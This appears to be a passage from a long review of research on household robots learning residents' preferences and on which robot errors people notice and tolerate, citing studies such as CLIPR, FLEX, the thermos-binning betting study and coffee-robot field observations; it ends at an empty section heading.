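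Demonstrations helped a great deal, but mainly in scenes arranged like those in training. In a new layout, satisfaction with skill preferences and user profiles was hardly better than before training. If a family moved its kitchen table, the robot could fail to apply much of what they had taught it.

The benchmark supplies more than 100 demonstrations per task on average, far more than a family would give. With the total fixed at about 2,250 demonstrations, the model learned more when they covered five layouts than when they covered two. It also helped to include the same tasks done without the preference, probably because comparing the two showed what the preference changed. The layout result suggests that a resident with time for four demonstrations should vary the starting point each time instead of repeating the same movement.

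Learning preferences can also make a robot worse at ordinary tasks. The model completed only 52% of the tasks that had no preference when it was trained on ordinary tasks and then on preferences, compared with 91% when it was trained on both together. The mixed training also helped the model respond to hints, such as "The mug just came out of the microwave", which implies that the robot should use the handle. Satisfaction of these implied preferences was 70% with mixed training and 43% with training on preferences alone. However, mixed training reduced the share of tasks completed under motion preferences from 90% to 67%.

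When a preference was incompatible with the task, the robot completed the task in 33% of attempts, followed the preference in 29%, and did neither in 38%. In a kitchen, doing neither could mean stopping with a full mug in the gripper. When two preferences contradicted each other, satisfaction fell from 63% to 48%, even though the robot got credit for whichever it satisfied better. The benchmark gives no credit for asking the user which preference matters more, so it can't show whether a robot would recognise the conflict.

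### Preferences written as rules

A robot can also store preferences as sentences, outside its trained policy. In 2023, Wu, Antonova and colleagues introduced TidyBot, a wheeled robot with an arm, to put things away. A user gives a few examples of where their belongings go, and a large language model summarises them as general rules, which the robot applies to other objects. Wu and colleagues reported that the method chose the right place for 91.2% of unseen objects in their text-based test, and that the physical robot put away 85.0% of objects correctly.

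TidyBot's method did much worse in later tests. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* compares it with a newer system, CLIPR, on three sets of household decisions. TidyBot's method scored 75% on ambiguous kitchen requests, 36% on Housekeep's tidying problems, and 31% on requests to fetch things. Some of these decisions depend on a ranking, such as Coke over Pepsi over Sprite, and a few examples of right answers may not show the whole ranking.

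To learn its rules, CLIPR looks through sample tasks for ways the options differ, such as hot or cold drinks, and asks the user about any it can't yet settle. It then writes a numbered list with entries like "Always serve drinks cold." With a language model playing the user, CLIPR scored 83%, 48% and 67% on the same three sets. Even the better method therefore put more than half of the Housekeep objects in the wrong place.

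A resident can read and delete rules written in plain language. Such rules are also easier to protect against a bad answer. When CLIPR's accuracy drops unexpectedly, it may ask another question and propose new rules, which it adopts only if they would have done at least as well as the old ones on the decisions it has checked since the last revision. In a test with a simulated user who deliberately gave misleading answers, this check rejected 25 of 33 proposed revisions and improved accuracy slightly. But the check can catch an error only if an earlier decision would expose it. For example, a new rule to throw away loose paper would pass if the robot had not yet encountered a drawing the resident wanted to keep.

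Thirty people aged 18 to 30 tried CLIPR, answering up to five questions about their kitchen preferences and judging its choices in written scenarios. CLIPR chose what they wanted in 84% of familiar scenarios, compared with 70% for a system that kept the raw conversation and 61% for one that learned from users' corrections. In scenarios with new objects or circumstances, CLIPR scored 87%, the raw-conversation system 85% and the correction-based system 81%.

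All but one participant agreed that CLIPR's rules described their preferences accurately, but the system still chose wrongly in about one in six familiar scenarios. A resident who reads and approves the rules has therefore not checked how the robot will apply them.

### Who decides what to teach

Conversations like CLIPR's take place before the robot starts work. Hu and colleagues compared such separate teaching with teaching during a chore. Eighteen people aged 19 to 33 wore smart glasses while they tidied three sets of five objects in a simulated home. With one set, they chose what to tell the robot. With another, the robot asked questions after they had finished, and with the third, it asked while they handled the objects. The robot could ask up to three questions per object. Participants rated each burden from 1 to 7, with 7 the greatest.

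| Measure | User decides what to teach | Robot asks afterwards | Robot asks during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of what the robot still needs to know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Having to recall the situation | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |
| People who ranked it first | 2 | 5 | 11 |

Because the robot asked questions, people didn't have to work out what it still had to learn, but their overall workload was no lower. The difference in interruption was too small to be conclusive, and some participants preferred to answer later. The burden of a question, c in the earlier calculation, therefore depends on when the robot asks and whom it asks. A robot could start by asking during the chore and let each resident postpone questions until the end.

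Participants never saw the robot use their answers to fetch or put away anything, so the study measures how teaching felt but not whether the lessons were correct or useful.

### People do not move the way they want robots to move

Guiding a robot arm takes practice, unlike answering a question about an object such as a cup. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026), by Moorman, Schalkwyk and their colleagues at Georgia Tech, cites a 2024 study by Aliasghari and colleagues in which non-experts got better at guiding an arm over several sessions. A resident's first demonstrations are therefore likely to be the least reliable, and a robot that doesn't revise what it learned from them will keep a beginner's errors.

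Practice may not solve the whole problem, because people can want a different movement from the one they demonstrate. Hertel, Nguyen and Cabrera at the University of Massachusetts Lowell studied this with ten people and then another twenty. Participants demonstrated household tasks, such as putting a dish in a dishwasher and closing the door. They then used a screen interface to explore other versions of the movement while the robot estimated what they preferred. When they moved on to a new task, the robot tried to reuse what it had learned from the last one.

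This reuse had limited value, because preferences differed between tasks as well as between people. How smoothly people wanted the robot to move depended significantly on the task. According to the publisher's announcement of the study, ELSP's *Automatic estimation and evaluation of multi-objective human preferences for learning from demonstration*, people also wanted the robot to move much more smoothly than they moved themselves, and they showed no overall preference for humanlike motion.

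That is a problem for the noisy-choice model, which assumes that people's behaviour varies around what they want. If every demonstration is jerkier than the person would like, more demonstrations will make the robot more certain that smoothness doesn't matter. A robot could avoid this by using the demonstration to learn where the dish goes, then performing the movement at two levels of smoothness and asking the person which is better. The Lowell tasks were short and used a single arm, so the details may not carry over to a humanoid. But people teaching a humanoid will probably still move differently from how they want it to move.

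### When a correction works today and fails tomorrow

A correction can fix a robot's behaviour without teaching it the reason. If a resident says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the robot might begin to avoid the laptop and seem to have learned the lesson, but still carry coffee over a phone that someone later leaves on the table.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and New York University, introduces FLEX, a system for this problem. The robots described earlier had a fixed list of features, such as height and distance from a laptop. FLEX lets a language model edit the list in three steps. In the coffee example, the model adds distance from the laptop, broadens that to distance from all electronics, and removes an irrelevant feature about a wooden bowl. The robot then learns from demonstrations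 how much each remaining feature matters.

The researchers compared FLEX with simpler methods in a small grid world, where the worst possible path scored 0 and the best scored 1. When the list needed all three kinds of edit, FLEX scored 0.99. A method that could only add features scored 0.69, one that could only remove them scored 0.83, and a language model that rewrote the list in one step scored 0.78.

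They then gave a simulated arm five corrections, changing the objects on the table after each one. FLEX learned the right behaviour after one or two corrections and kept it, even when retested on earlier scenes. The other methods got worse with more corrections because they collected irrelevant features or fitted the latest scene too closely, so a family using one of them could make its robot worse by correcting it.

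Twelve people, five of them with little or no experience of robots, later typed corrections for FLEX and two of the simpler methods. Each person worked through five scenes per method, such as a robot carrying coffee near electronics or a lit candle near tissues. They watched the arm in simulation because some of the other methods produced erratic movements that would have been unsafe on a real one. They rated FLEX significantly better than both alternatives at understanding what they meant, but not significantly easier to use. The researchers also combined these corrections with experts' demonstrations on a physical arm, and FLEX again learned the intended behaviour by the end of the sequence.

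The researchers chose the preferences in advance, and all of them were common sense. FLEX relies on a language model to infer why people say things, which works for laptops and coffee but less well for personal reasons. If a resident tells the robot to stay away from one chipped mug because it belonged to her father, FLEX might apply the instruction to all fragile crockery. It also ignores degree. Telling the robot to "stay even further away from the laptop" doesn't make it avoid the laptop more strongly, because the laptop is already on the list.

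### Checking a lesson before the robot uses it

People could catch some of these errors by testing a lesson first. *Teaching the Teacher* (Moorman, Luebbers and colleagues, 2026) studies three ways of testing lessons that people teach a robot arm by demonstration.

The simplest method is replay, in which the robot performs the new skill while the resident watches. The resident sees how the robot really behaves, including any mistakes, but a badly taught robot can break something. The resident should therefore use an empty plastic cup for the first replay.

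In an augmented-reality preview, the person wears a headset and sees a virtual robot perform the skill in the real room. They can try the skill with objects in different places without the risk of a real arm knocking something over. But the preview can show only what its software models. If the software doesn't model liquids, a path may look fine even though the real robot would spill coffee from a mug.

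Automated feedback comes before the person has demonstrated anything. A language model checks whether the skills in the person's plan for dividing up a job will also cover later tasks. For example, someone might plan to teach "move the mug from the table to the rack" as one movement. The feedback could suggest teaching "pick up a mug" and "place it in the rack" separately, so that the robot can also fetch a mug from the sofa. Moorman and colleagues compared using both automated feedback and augmented reality with using either one alone, and with a basic system that offered only physical replay.

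Two other projects use augmented reality. Kari and Abtahi (2026) label the objects in a room with what the robot can and can't do to them, which could keep a resident from trying to teach it a task it can't do. In *Train your robot in AR*, people wearing headsets taught a holographic robot simple tasks in a virtual kitchen, and the robot gave feedback and asked questions when it was unsure. Neither method can show that a physical robot will perform a task well after being taught it.

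All these checks work only if the person tests the right case. Someone who has taught the robot to throw away bottles will probably preview it with a bottle and see nothing wrong, because the mistake appears only with the thermos. A better design would have the robot choose what to preview. It could look for objects in the home that it would treat differently after the new lesson, and show the ones for which a mistake would be most serious.

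The Georgia Tech group plans to test these aids with people who care for older adults, including nurses, therapists, relatives and neighbours. Moorman and colleagues published the protocol in August 2026, and there are no results yet. Participants with no background in robotics or computing will teach a pair of robot arms in a house built for research. To test the effect of training, one group will come for three visits and spend the first on lessons and videos about dividing tasks into skills, while the other will skip that visit. Both groups will have all three aids on the remaining visits and will invent their own tasks on the last one. The researchers will measure how much of each task the robot completes and how closely people's expectations match its performance. The second measure is especially relevant to safety because someone who overestimates what a robot has learned will leave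 it alone too soon.

### Teaching through a go-between

Residents may also get help from someone who already knows how to control the robot. In *Pack It My Way*, Kotapati, Gao and Lin (2026) compared a human expert with an automated voice agent in this role. Twelve people aged 19 to 40 told a robot arm where to put an object in a container that already held two others. Their three tasks were to protect a fragile object from a heavy one, choose how tightly to pack the objects, and put related objects together.

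In each task, the robot put the object in a preset place, and the participant corrected it through one of the go-betweens. The researchers then rearranged the other two objects to see whether the robot could apply the correction to the new arrangement. The expert had more than 200 hours of practice. When a participant held up an open palm, the robot stopped, and the expert steered the arm while the participant gave directions. The voice agent took a single spoken instruction, such as "Group it with Object 2", and matched its keywords to a position without using a large language model. Participants had a card listing the phrases it accepted.

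The corrected placements were equally good with the expert and the voice agent for tight packing and grouping, to within 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The study couldn't establish this for protecting the fragile object, the task where an error would do the most damage. Eight participants found the two equally easy to use. Five considered the expert more reliable, three the voice agent, and four saw no difference.

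After the researchers moved the other objects, the grouping lessons taught through the voice agent worked significantly less well. The robot had stored each lesson as a direction and a distance, which can lose the reason for the placement. The study scored grouping as

1 − (distance to related object) / (distance to related object + distance to unrelated object)

If the robot learns to put a mug 5 cm to the right of another mug, and the nearest unrelated object is 15 cm away, the score is 0.75. If someone later puts a bottle 5 cm beyond that spot, the score drops to 0.5 even if the robot follows its lesson exactly. But the robot stored the expert's lessons in the same form, and those did not get significantly worse, so the format may not be the only cause.

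Packing scores rose after the objects moved, but the rise is weak evidence of learning. The researchers scored tightness by the area of the triangle formed by the three objects' centres, which is zero whenever the objects are in a straight line, however far apart they are. A small triangle also counts as good even if the participant asked for loose packing. A test of preference learning should score the robot against what each person asked for.

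### Learning from experts' takeovers

An expert's steering can also become training data. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence described π\*0.6, a vision-language-action model that learns from demonstrations, from experts' takeovers and from its own attempts. A second network estimates how far the robot is from finishing, and the training favours actions that brought it closer. The robot's tasks included folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. The company reported that on some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the work completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate.

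This result is important because it comes from physical robots doing long tasks. But if the failure rate fell from 20% to 10%, a robot that did 20 chores a day would still fail at two of them. The method also rewards the robot for finishing a task such as folding towels, regardless of how the family likes it done. The company's experts don't know a particular household's preferences unless somebody tells them.

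### When several people teach the same robot

People who live together will give the robot conflicting corrections, and one of them may later move out. In *Who Taught the Robot That?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) examined whether the robot can then forget what that person taught it. In their main simulation, a robot carried an object through one of two gaps in a wall and put it down on the other side. Three scripted users disagreed about which gap to use, how fast to move and where to put the object. Each user had four sessions of ten attempts, and the robot retrained after every session.

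The researchers then tried to remove one user's influence from the robot and compared the result with a robot produced by rerunning the whole history without that user. Only a simulation allows this comparison, because the remaining residents of a real home can't live through the same weeks again.

Deleting a person's corrections and repeating the remaining sessions in their original order brought the robot as close to the target as random variation in training allowed. Retraining on all the remaining data at once, the more obvious method, left it 1.3 times as far from the target as random variation would explain, even when the users took full control for each correction. The order mattered because later sessions should be the last to shape the policy, and mixing the data prevents this.

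No method fully worked when users only nudged the robot. The simulation recorded a nudge as

a = (1 − α) × a<sub>robot</sub> + α × a<sub>person</sub>

Here a<sub>robot</sub> is what the robot would have done, a<sub>person</sub> is what the person wanted, and α is how far the person moved the robot towards their choice. Suppose Anna has taught the robot to put mugs 10 cm left of the sink, and Ben wants them right beside it. If Ben nudges the robot with α = 0.3, it records a position 7 cm left of the sink. After Anna moves out, the household can delete all her corrections, but Ben's recorded correction still contains most of her habit. For moderate nudges, replaying the sessions in order left the robot following the removed user's preferences two to six percentage points too often. Many of the pushes described earlier are closer to nudges than to takeovers, so this is probably the usual case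 in homes.

A household could instead keep correcting the robot until the old habit fades. The researchers tested this with a user who, among other habits, preferred one gap. At first, the robot used that gap 66 percentage points more often than it would have without this user. After eight more rounds with people who all preferred the other gap, the excess was still 10 points, because the robot kept training on the first user's corrections. When the researchers also deleted those corrections, the excess fell to 1 point.

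The researchers stored each user's preferences in a small add-on inside the network, but this did not solve the problem because the add-ons had learned to work together. In a second simulation, with a robot arm, deleting one add-on cut task success from 76% to 2%. A list of written preferences, each labelled with the name of the person who stated it, should be much easier to edit, which is another reason to store where the thermos goes as a setting and leave only the movement to the trained policy.

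The log of corrections also did not reliably show who had taught the robot a behaviour. The log was enough to identify one clearly harmful user among three in 85% to 95% of runs. But when six users merely had different preferences, replaying the log ranked their influence no better than counting how often each had corrected the robot. A family may therefore not be able to find out reliably who taught the robot to bin thermoses, and the log is itself a detailed record of what everyone did.

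Pathak and Krishna found small effects. Even before any removal, the robot differed from the target by only 1 to 1.75 times the random variation in training. The networks were small, and the users never changed their minds.

The experiment also does not settle what a robot should do when people who live together disagree. Personal belongings are easier, because the robot can follow the owner's preference. For shared objects, the robot could ask everyone once and store the answer, but it should not take an irreversible action if any resident objects.

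### What scripted users and short sessions leave out

A scripted user knows its preferences from the start and usually notices every violation, while real residents do neither. CLIPR, for instance, assumes that the user accepts or rejects every decision. If a robot puts away 40 objects a day, the user would have to judge 280 decisions a week, and the evidence on silence suggests that most would get no response.

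Studies with real people avoid only some of this artificiality. Participants in Losey and colleagues' studies and in the tests of FLEX had to teach a preference that the researchers had chosen, so none of them discovered a preference by seeing the robot violate it. In the packing study, the "fragile" object had the same shape and weight as the others, so nobody had a real reason to protect it.

The studies also had few participants, and most were young. The studies of CLIPR, the smart glasses and the packing robot included nobody over 40, although older people are among those most likely to need a home robot's help. Even if all 12 people in a study teach a robot safely, the share of people who can't could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence.

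Each person who taught through the glasses had a session of about an hour, with up to 15 questions per round. Someone who tolerates that once, for payment, might turn the questions off by the second week at home. Errors that build on each other are also hard to see in short sessions. Kotapati and colleagues reset the scene before every trial, which makes the comparison fair. In a home, a thermos that the robot puts in the wrong cupboard may still be there a month later, and a robot that learns from how the home is arranged could mistake its own error for the residents' preference.

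## Experiments on which robot mistakes people tolerate

When a robot puts a thermos in the wrong cupboard and nobody corrects it, the household may not have noticed, or may not mind. Researchers have studied both possibilities by making robots fail on purpose and recording how people respond.

### Betting on a robot after watching it fail

Violette and colleagues sorted failures using a psychological classification of human error. A slip is a correct plan carried out badly, a lapse is a correct plan forgotten partway through, and a mistake is a wrong plan carried out smoothly. A robot that has misread a preference makes mistakes, since it may skillfully carry out the wrong plan, such as throwing away a thermos that its owner wanted to keep.

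The 326 participants read that a robot arm would put a disposable plastic bottle in the trash. Before each video, they bet $2 on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. The researchers counted confidence in the robot as positive and confidence in the coin as negative, giving a perceived reliability score from −5 to 5. Someone who bets on the robot with confidence 3 and then on the coin with confidence 2 drops from 3 to −2, a change of −5.

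For each kind of failure, one group saw only the failure, and another saw the robot go on to put the bottle in the trash. The table shows the average change in perceived reliability after that video.

| What the robot did first | Type | Failure only | Failure, then success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle instead of gripping it | Slip | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Reached for the bottle, then froze | Lapse | −2.46 | +1.60 |
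| Put a marker pen in a mug | Mistake | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Put a stapler in the trash | Mistake | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the trash | Mistake | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| No failure | – | – | +1.31 |

People lost the most confidence after the slip, which left the bottle on the table and did no damage. On average, they lost none when the robot threw away a thermos with years of use left.

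Of the 26 people who saw the thermos video without seeing a success afterwards, 42% thought the robot had succeeded. With so few viewers, the true share who would miss the error could be anywhere from about a quarter to three fifths. The thermos was the only mistake in the original protocol, and the researchers added the stapler and the marker after this result to see how people judged a more obvious mistake.

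Participants' written reasons suggest that they gave the robot credit for moving well. Nearly half of those who saw the slip or the lapse cited the failure when explaining their next bet, compared with 5 of the 26 who saw the thermos and 3 of the 30 who saw the stapler. One person who had watched the stapler go into the trash believed in the robot's abilities but wasn't sure it would pick up the right item. The researchers suggest that a thermos may have seemed close enough to a bottle, or that people gave partial credit because the trash was the right destination. Either would be a problem in a household, because a misread preference usually leads to an action close to the right one, such as putting the right mug in the wrong cupboard.

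Later successes quickly restored confidence. After two more videos in which the robot succeeded, 95% of all participants bet on it with a confidence of at least 3. Average confidence was still slightly lower among people whose first video had shown only a failure (3.88) than among the rest (4.58).

The evidence that the five failures differ is weak. The p-value for the overall comparison was 0.034, but it rose to 0.068 after correction for multiple tests, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Participants also watched online, couldn't stop the robot, and didn't know that a person was steering the arm. An owner would care more about their own thermos than these strangers did, but might be in another room when the robot failed.

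### Why complaints are a poor alarm

If people respond this way at home, they will complain most about clumsiness and least about misread preferences. Suppose a robot drops ten things a month and wrongly bins two, and residents report 80% of the drops but only 20% of the binned objects. On average, the manufacturer will receive eight reports a month about drops and 0.4 about binned objects. Drops are five times as common but produce twenty times as many complaints. An engineer who starts with the most common complaint will improve the grip, and residents will then have less reason to watch the robot.

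A robot that learns from silence has the same problem. Suppose a watching resident would notice and object 58% of the time when the robot wrongly put a thermos in the bin. Three independent silences would then raise the robot's confidence that the thermos belongs there from 0.5 to 0.93.

Showing residents what is in the holding box before emptying it would help with both problems, because the robot would no longer depend on them to notice the error unprompted. Some evidence suggests that such displays expose hidden errors. *Errors and mistakes in human-robot interactions* (Giuliani, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which a robot displayed its transcript of people's speech. People often saw the robot's action as a problem only after reading it. The study itself, *Should robots display what they hear?*, notes that participants may treat a robot's behaviour as entirely appropriate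 even when it is a technical error.

### Reactions to a coffee robot

People react much more reliably when an error is obvious and affects them. For *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) put a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for about three weeks and recorded 49 people over 39 visits, with no experimenter present. They programmed the robot to skip a step now and then, such as inserting the capsule or placing the cup, and it also made unplanned errors. All but one of the 43 errors drew a reaction. For 25 of the errors, someone also volunteered information about what went wrong, such as one person's suggestion that the machine hadn't pressed hard enough to puncture the capsule.

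These figures are compatible with the thermos result. A person who orders coffee and gets hot water will almost certainly notice the error, and none of the planned errors involved a wrong guess about what someone wanted. The study shows that people respond to failures they can see, but it doesn't show that they would notice a drawing missing from a table.

People in groups volunteered explanations for 22 of 23 errors, often while working out together what had gone wrong, but people on their own did so for only 3 of 20. A robot in the home of someone who lives alone may therefore learn that something is wrong but seldom be told what it is.

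The commonest reactions were also the least informative. The table compares reactions to errors with behaviour during the rest of the visits.

| Reaction | Share of errors that drew it | Share of visits with it at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
| Physically helping the robot | 44% | 0% |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |
| Freezing | 14% | 0% |

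The two columns count different things, so they are only roughly comparable. Still, a robot that treated smiles as approval would be wrong much of the time, while a grimace or an attempt to help is good evidence of an error. *Working with troubles and failures in conversation between humans and robots*, a workshop report, describes similar findings from two large collections of video, in which people often smiled and sometimes stopped moving when a robot made a mistake.

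Thirteen visits included more than one error. In nine of them, people stepped in to help, for example by fetching a cup for the robot. In six, they disengaged by looking at their phones or walking away, and in seven they spoke more negatively, predicting the next failure or jeering at the robot. Some people responded in more than one way. Disengagement is the most worrying response if a robot learns from corrections, because people who stop watching after repeated failures can't correct its later mistakes.

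Some of the later errors happened because people tried to help in the wrong way and the robot couldn't recognise what they had done. A home robot that logged such an error as its own would learn the wrong lesson from it.

People also reacted to things that weren't errors. The robot sometimes took two cups at once so that the coffee wouldn't be too hot to hold, and some people mistook this for a malfunction. A robot that learned only from their reactions might switch to a single cup and burn someone's fingers. Learning should therefore not be able to change precautions like this.

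### Turning a reaction into a lesson

A robot can use a person's reactions to decide when to ask whether something has gone wrong. In *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025) built a system that tracks the user's facial movements and listens to what they say. If a reaction suggests an error, and the robot is moving or has moved in the past three seconds, the robot pauses and asks something like "Is everything going according to plan?" If the user answers that nothing is wrong, the system temporarily becomes less sensitive to facial expressions.

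The researchers tested the new system with 28 people, who built a small bench with a robot arm and then told the arm how to pack objects into boxes. Half of them used the new system, and half used a robot that relied on them to report errors. The new system detected errors after an average of 9.0 seconds during assembly, compared with 11.2 seconds for the other robot, and after 4.8 seconds during packing, compared with 6.7 seconds.

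In both tasks, the new system caught every error that participants said they had seen. The researchers counted no other errors, so errors that nobody noticed could not lower its score. The system caught 38.5% of the counted errors during assembly and 53.8% during packing from participants' reactions alone, and participants reported the rest aloud.

The most useful result for a home robot may be that some participants were reluctant to report errors. One hadn't planned to mention an error because they weren't sure the robot could fix it, but told the robot when it asked. Another felt uncomfortable saying that the robot had done something wrong. Some residents will probably be reluctant too, and a question makes it easier for them to speak. But if a resident politely answers that everything is fine when it isn't, this system will become less sensitive to their next frown.

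The system used the answers only to adjust its sensitivity, and the researchers left further learning to future work. But the answers also contained preferences a robot could store as rules. For example, one participant volunteered that an item belonged in the food box, not the office box. A robot should respond to a reaction by asking a question, then learn the preference from the answer.

### Earlier experiments with household robots

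Research on faulty home robots began by testing whether people would still do what such a robot asked. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015), Salem, Lakatos and colleagues had people interact with a home companion robot that behaved either correctly or erratically. The robot then asked them to do odd things, such as water a plant with orange juice, throw away letters, or use a password to access private information on a laptop. *Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker* (2017) describes the setting as a specially adapted suburban house.

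Participants rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but they were about as willing to follow its requests as those of a robot without faults. Their willingness did depend on whether the action could be undone. This suggests that a resident may say they don't trust a robot and still let it clear the table. But Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2018) point out in *The impact of peoples’ personal dispositions and personalities on their trust* that some participants thought they were doing what the experimenter wanted. People may therefore be less willing to obey a robot at home than in a study.

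Rossi and her colleagues had already run two experiments on how serious different household errors seem. In the first, *Human Perceptions of the Severity of Domestic Robot Errors* (2017), 50 people rated 20 imagined errors from 1 (small) to 7 (big). They rated putting a phone in the toaster to charge it as the biggest error (6.18), followed by telling a visitor the owner's private information (6.12). The vision-language models in RobotValues, by contrast, tended to neglect privacy.

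Other ratings did not match the likely harm. People gave 4.04 to a robot that brings an orange when asked for coffee and 3.90 to one that knocks over a beautiful vase. The difference is too small to mean much, but the ratings should be further apart, because knocking over the vase can't be undone. Leftover food in the washing machine scored 5.58, slightly more than a dishwasher tablet in place of a painkiller (5.28), even though swallowing the tablet could badly injure someone.

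About half of the participants also answered open questions, and 60% of those described small errors as reversible ones that the robot can deal with. That is a sensible rule, close to the one proposed earlier for deciding when to ask. The rating for the vase suggests that people don't always apply it to particular cases. One participant wanted to know how much the imaginary robot had cost, because she would tolerate less from an expensive one. People who have paid for a robot may therefore be stricter than volunteers.

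The second experiment, reported in *How the Timing and Magnitude of Robot Errors Influence Peoples’ Trust*, used an interactive story in which a robot called Jace did ten tasks before a fire started in the kitchen. For most readers, Jace made errors in the first three and last three tasks. The researchers analysed the choices of 154 people. Those who had seen severe errors at both the start and the end were especially likely to refuse to let Jace deal with the fire. Those who had seen only small errors mostly chose to fight it with Jace. Whether the severe errors came early or late made no significant difference.

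Jace's severe errors were mistakes in the sense used by Violette and colleagues, since putting a phone in a toaster is a wrong plan carried out smoothly. Yet they clearly damaged trust, while binning the thermos did not. This is most likely because the story showed readers the phone in the toaster, so they could hardly miss the error or its danger. People can be strict about mistakes when they recognise the consequences, but they have no chance to do so if a robot bins a drawing while they are out.

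In a third study, people liked a faulty robot more than a flawless one. In *To err is robot* (2017), Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues had 45 people talk to a small humanoid and follow its instructions for building with Lego. For 21 of them, the robot made eight errors, such as pausing for 15 seconds, repeating a word as if stuck, or failing to grasp a piece. Those 21 rated its likeability at 4.30 out of 5, compared with 3.93 from people whose robot made no errors. The two groups' ratings of the robot's intelligence did not differ significantly. The researchers relate the higher likeability to the pratfall effect, in which a blunder makes a competent person more attractive.

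The finding doesn't transfer to a robot that carries hot coffee, because nothing in the study could hurt anyone, none of the objects belonged to the participants, and most of the errors were breaks in conversation. The finding also appears to conflict with the betting study, in which a failed grasp lowered confidence in the robot the most. But people can like a clumsy robot without expecting it to succeed, and only the betting study asked them to risk money on the next attempt.

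The Lego study also supports watching people as well as listening to them. Of the 21 people with the faulty robot, 18 visibly reacted to its errors. Only 15 said in interviews afterwards that they had noticed any, including the three who hadn't visibly reacted, so six people reacted to errors but didn't report noticing them.

Other researchers have found smaller effects, or effects that depend on the task. Flook, Shrinah and colleagues ran two laboratory studies with 160 people in total for *On the Impact of Different Types of Errors on Trust*. Errors lowered trust slightly, with no significant difference between technical failures and bad decisions. The researchers doubt that short laboratory sessions can measure trust well. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), younger adults lost trust when a robot made errors while bathing someone in bed, then regained it even though the errors continued.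 When the task was feeding, their trust stayed low. People who need such a robot every day may respond differently.

In these studies, people rated a robot lower when they recognised an error that mattered to them. The findings differ on which type of error lowered ratings most, probably because the stakes and how easy the error was to see varied between studies. None of the studies followed people who had lost something of their own.

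### Apologies, explanations and fixing the error

Mirnig and colleagues summarise a 2010 online survey by Lee and colleagues on a service robot that made a mistake. People liked the robot more and saw it as more competent if it apologised. If it offered compensation, such as a refund, they were more satisfied with the service but hesitant to use the robot again. In a 2016 survey by Brooks and colleagues, people judged a failed robot less harshly if it asked a person for help or tried another approach, though the benefit depended on the task, the severity of the failure and the risk.

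A robot can't fully restore trust through what it says after an error. *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors*, a study of robots that take the wrong action, makes this point in its title. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) reports that a robot's expressions restored some trust after errors on construction-style tasks, but that performance mattered more. People became less willing to give the robot work after as few as two errors. The paper recommends that robots automatically ask for confirmation or switch to a safer fallback after repeated errors. Researchers are still testing which kind of apology works best. In *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology*, Kim, Cha and Jo (2026) expect that jokes will help after minor errors but may backfire after serious ones. They have not yet run the experiment.

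A robot that learns could gain more from explaining a mistake than from apologizing for it, because an explanation can show the owner which rule to correct. For example, a robot that threw away a thermos might say, "I put it in the bin because I thought it was a disposable bottle." Stiber, Taylor and Huang cite evidence that people see a robot as more intelligent when it explains a failure without being asked. In their own interviews, nine people wanted a robot to involve them more when the stakes were high, the recovery was complicated or the task naturally included them.

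Correcting a mistake quickly is probably the best way to repair trust, provided that the robot corrects the right thing. *Repairing Human Trust by Promptly Correcting Robot Mistakes* (2021) proposes a system that uses a person's spoken concern to locate the problem and correct it before the task fails. Giuliani and colleagues describe a wearable gripping device that let users take over when it made an error. Users' trust fell at first and recovered once the device became reliable again.

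In the betting study, however, people's confidence recovered even when the harm might have remained. The robot that binned the thermos and then the bottle gained 1.93 points, compared with 1.31 for the robot that binned only the bottle. The difference was not significant, but there was no sign that the lost thermos counted against the robot. The study defined success as the bottle reaching the trash, whether or not the thermos came out again. A household would want the thermos back, and would want the robot to change its rule so that it didn't throw out the next one.

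Restoring an owner's trust can increase the harm if the robot still follows the rule that caused its mistake. Suppose a robot wrongly bins one object a month and its owner checks half of the rubbish bags before collection. The owner will lose about six objects a year. If an apology persuades the owner to check only one bag in five, the loss rises to nearly ten. A robot should therefore apologise only when it also corrects the rule, and it should show the owner what it will do differently.

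### Tolerance compared with harm

For each error, the table shows how people responded and the harm it could do in a home. Cells marked "(data)" rest on measurements, and the others are estimates. The whole harm column is estimated because none of these experiments measured lasting harm. Severity ratings run from 1 to 7, with higher ratings meaning less tolerance.

| Error | How people responded | Likely harm in a home | Study |
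|---|---|---|---|
| Fails to grip a bottle | Reliability −3.40 (data) | None, since the robot can try again | Violette and colleagues |
| Freezes beside a bottle | Reliability −2.46 (data) | Usually none, but serious beside a hot stove | Violette and colleagues |
| Puts a marker in a mug | Reliability −1.68 (data) | Almost none | Violette and colleagues |
| Bins a thermos | Reliability +0.19; 42% saw a success (data) | Permanent loss after the rubbish collection | Violette and colleagues |
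| Pauses, repeats words or fumbles Lego | Liked more than a flawless robot (data) | None | Mirnig and colleagues |
| Brings an orange instead of coffee | Severity 4.04 (data) | None | Rossi and colleagues |
| Breaks a vase | Severity 3.90 (data) | Permanent loss and sharp pieces | Rossi and colleagues |
| Brings a dishwasher tablet instead of a painkiller | Severity 5.28 (data) | Serious injury if someone swallows it | Rossi and colleagues |
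| Tells a visitor a secret | Severity 6.12 (data) | Cannot be undone | Rossi and colleagues |
| Bins a child's drawing | Probably unnoticed at first | Permanent loss after the rubbish collection | None |
| Serves ordinary bread to a guest with coeliac disease | Probably unnoticed until the guest is ill | Illness | None |

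## Field trials of assistive and care robots

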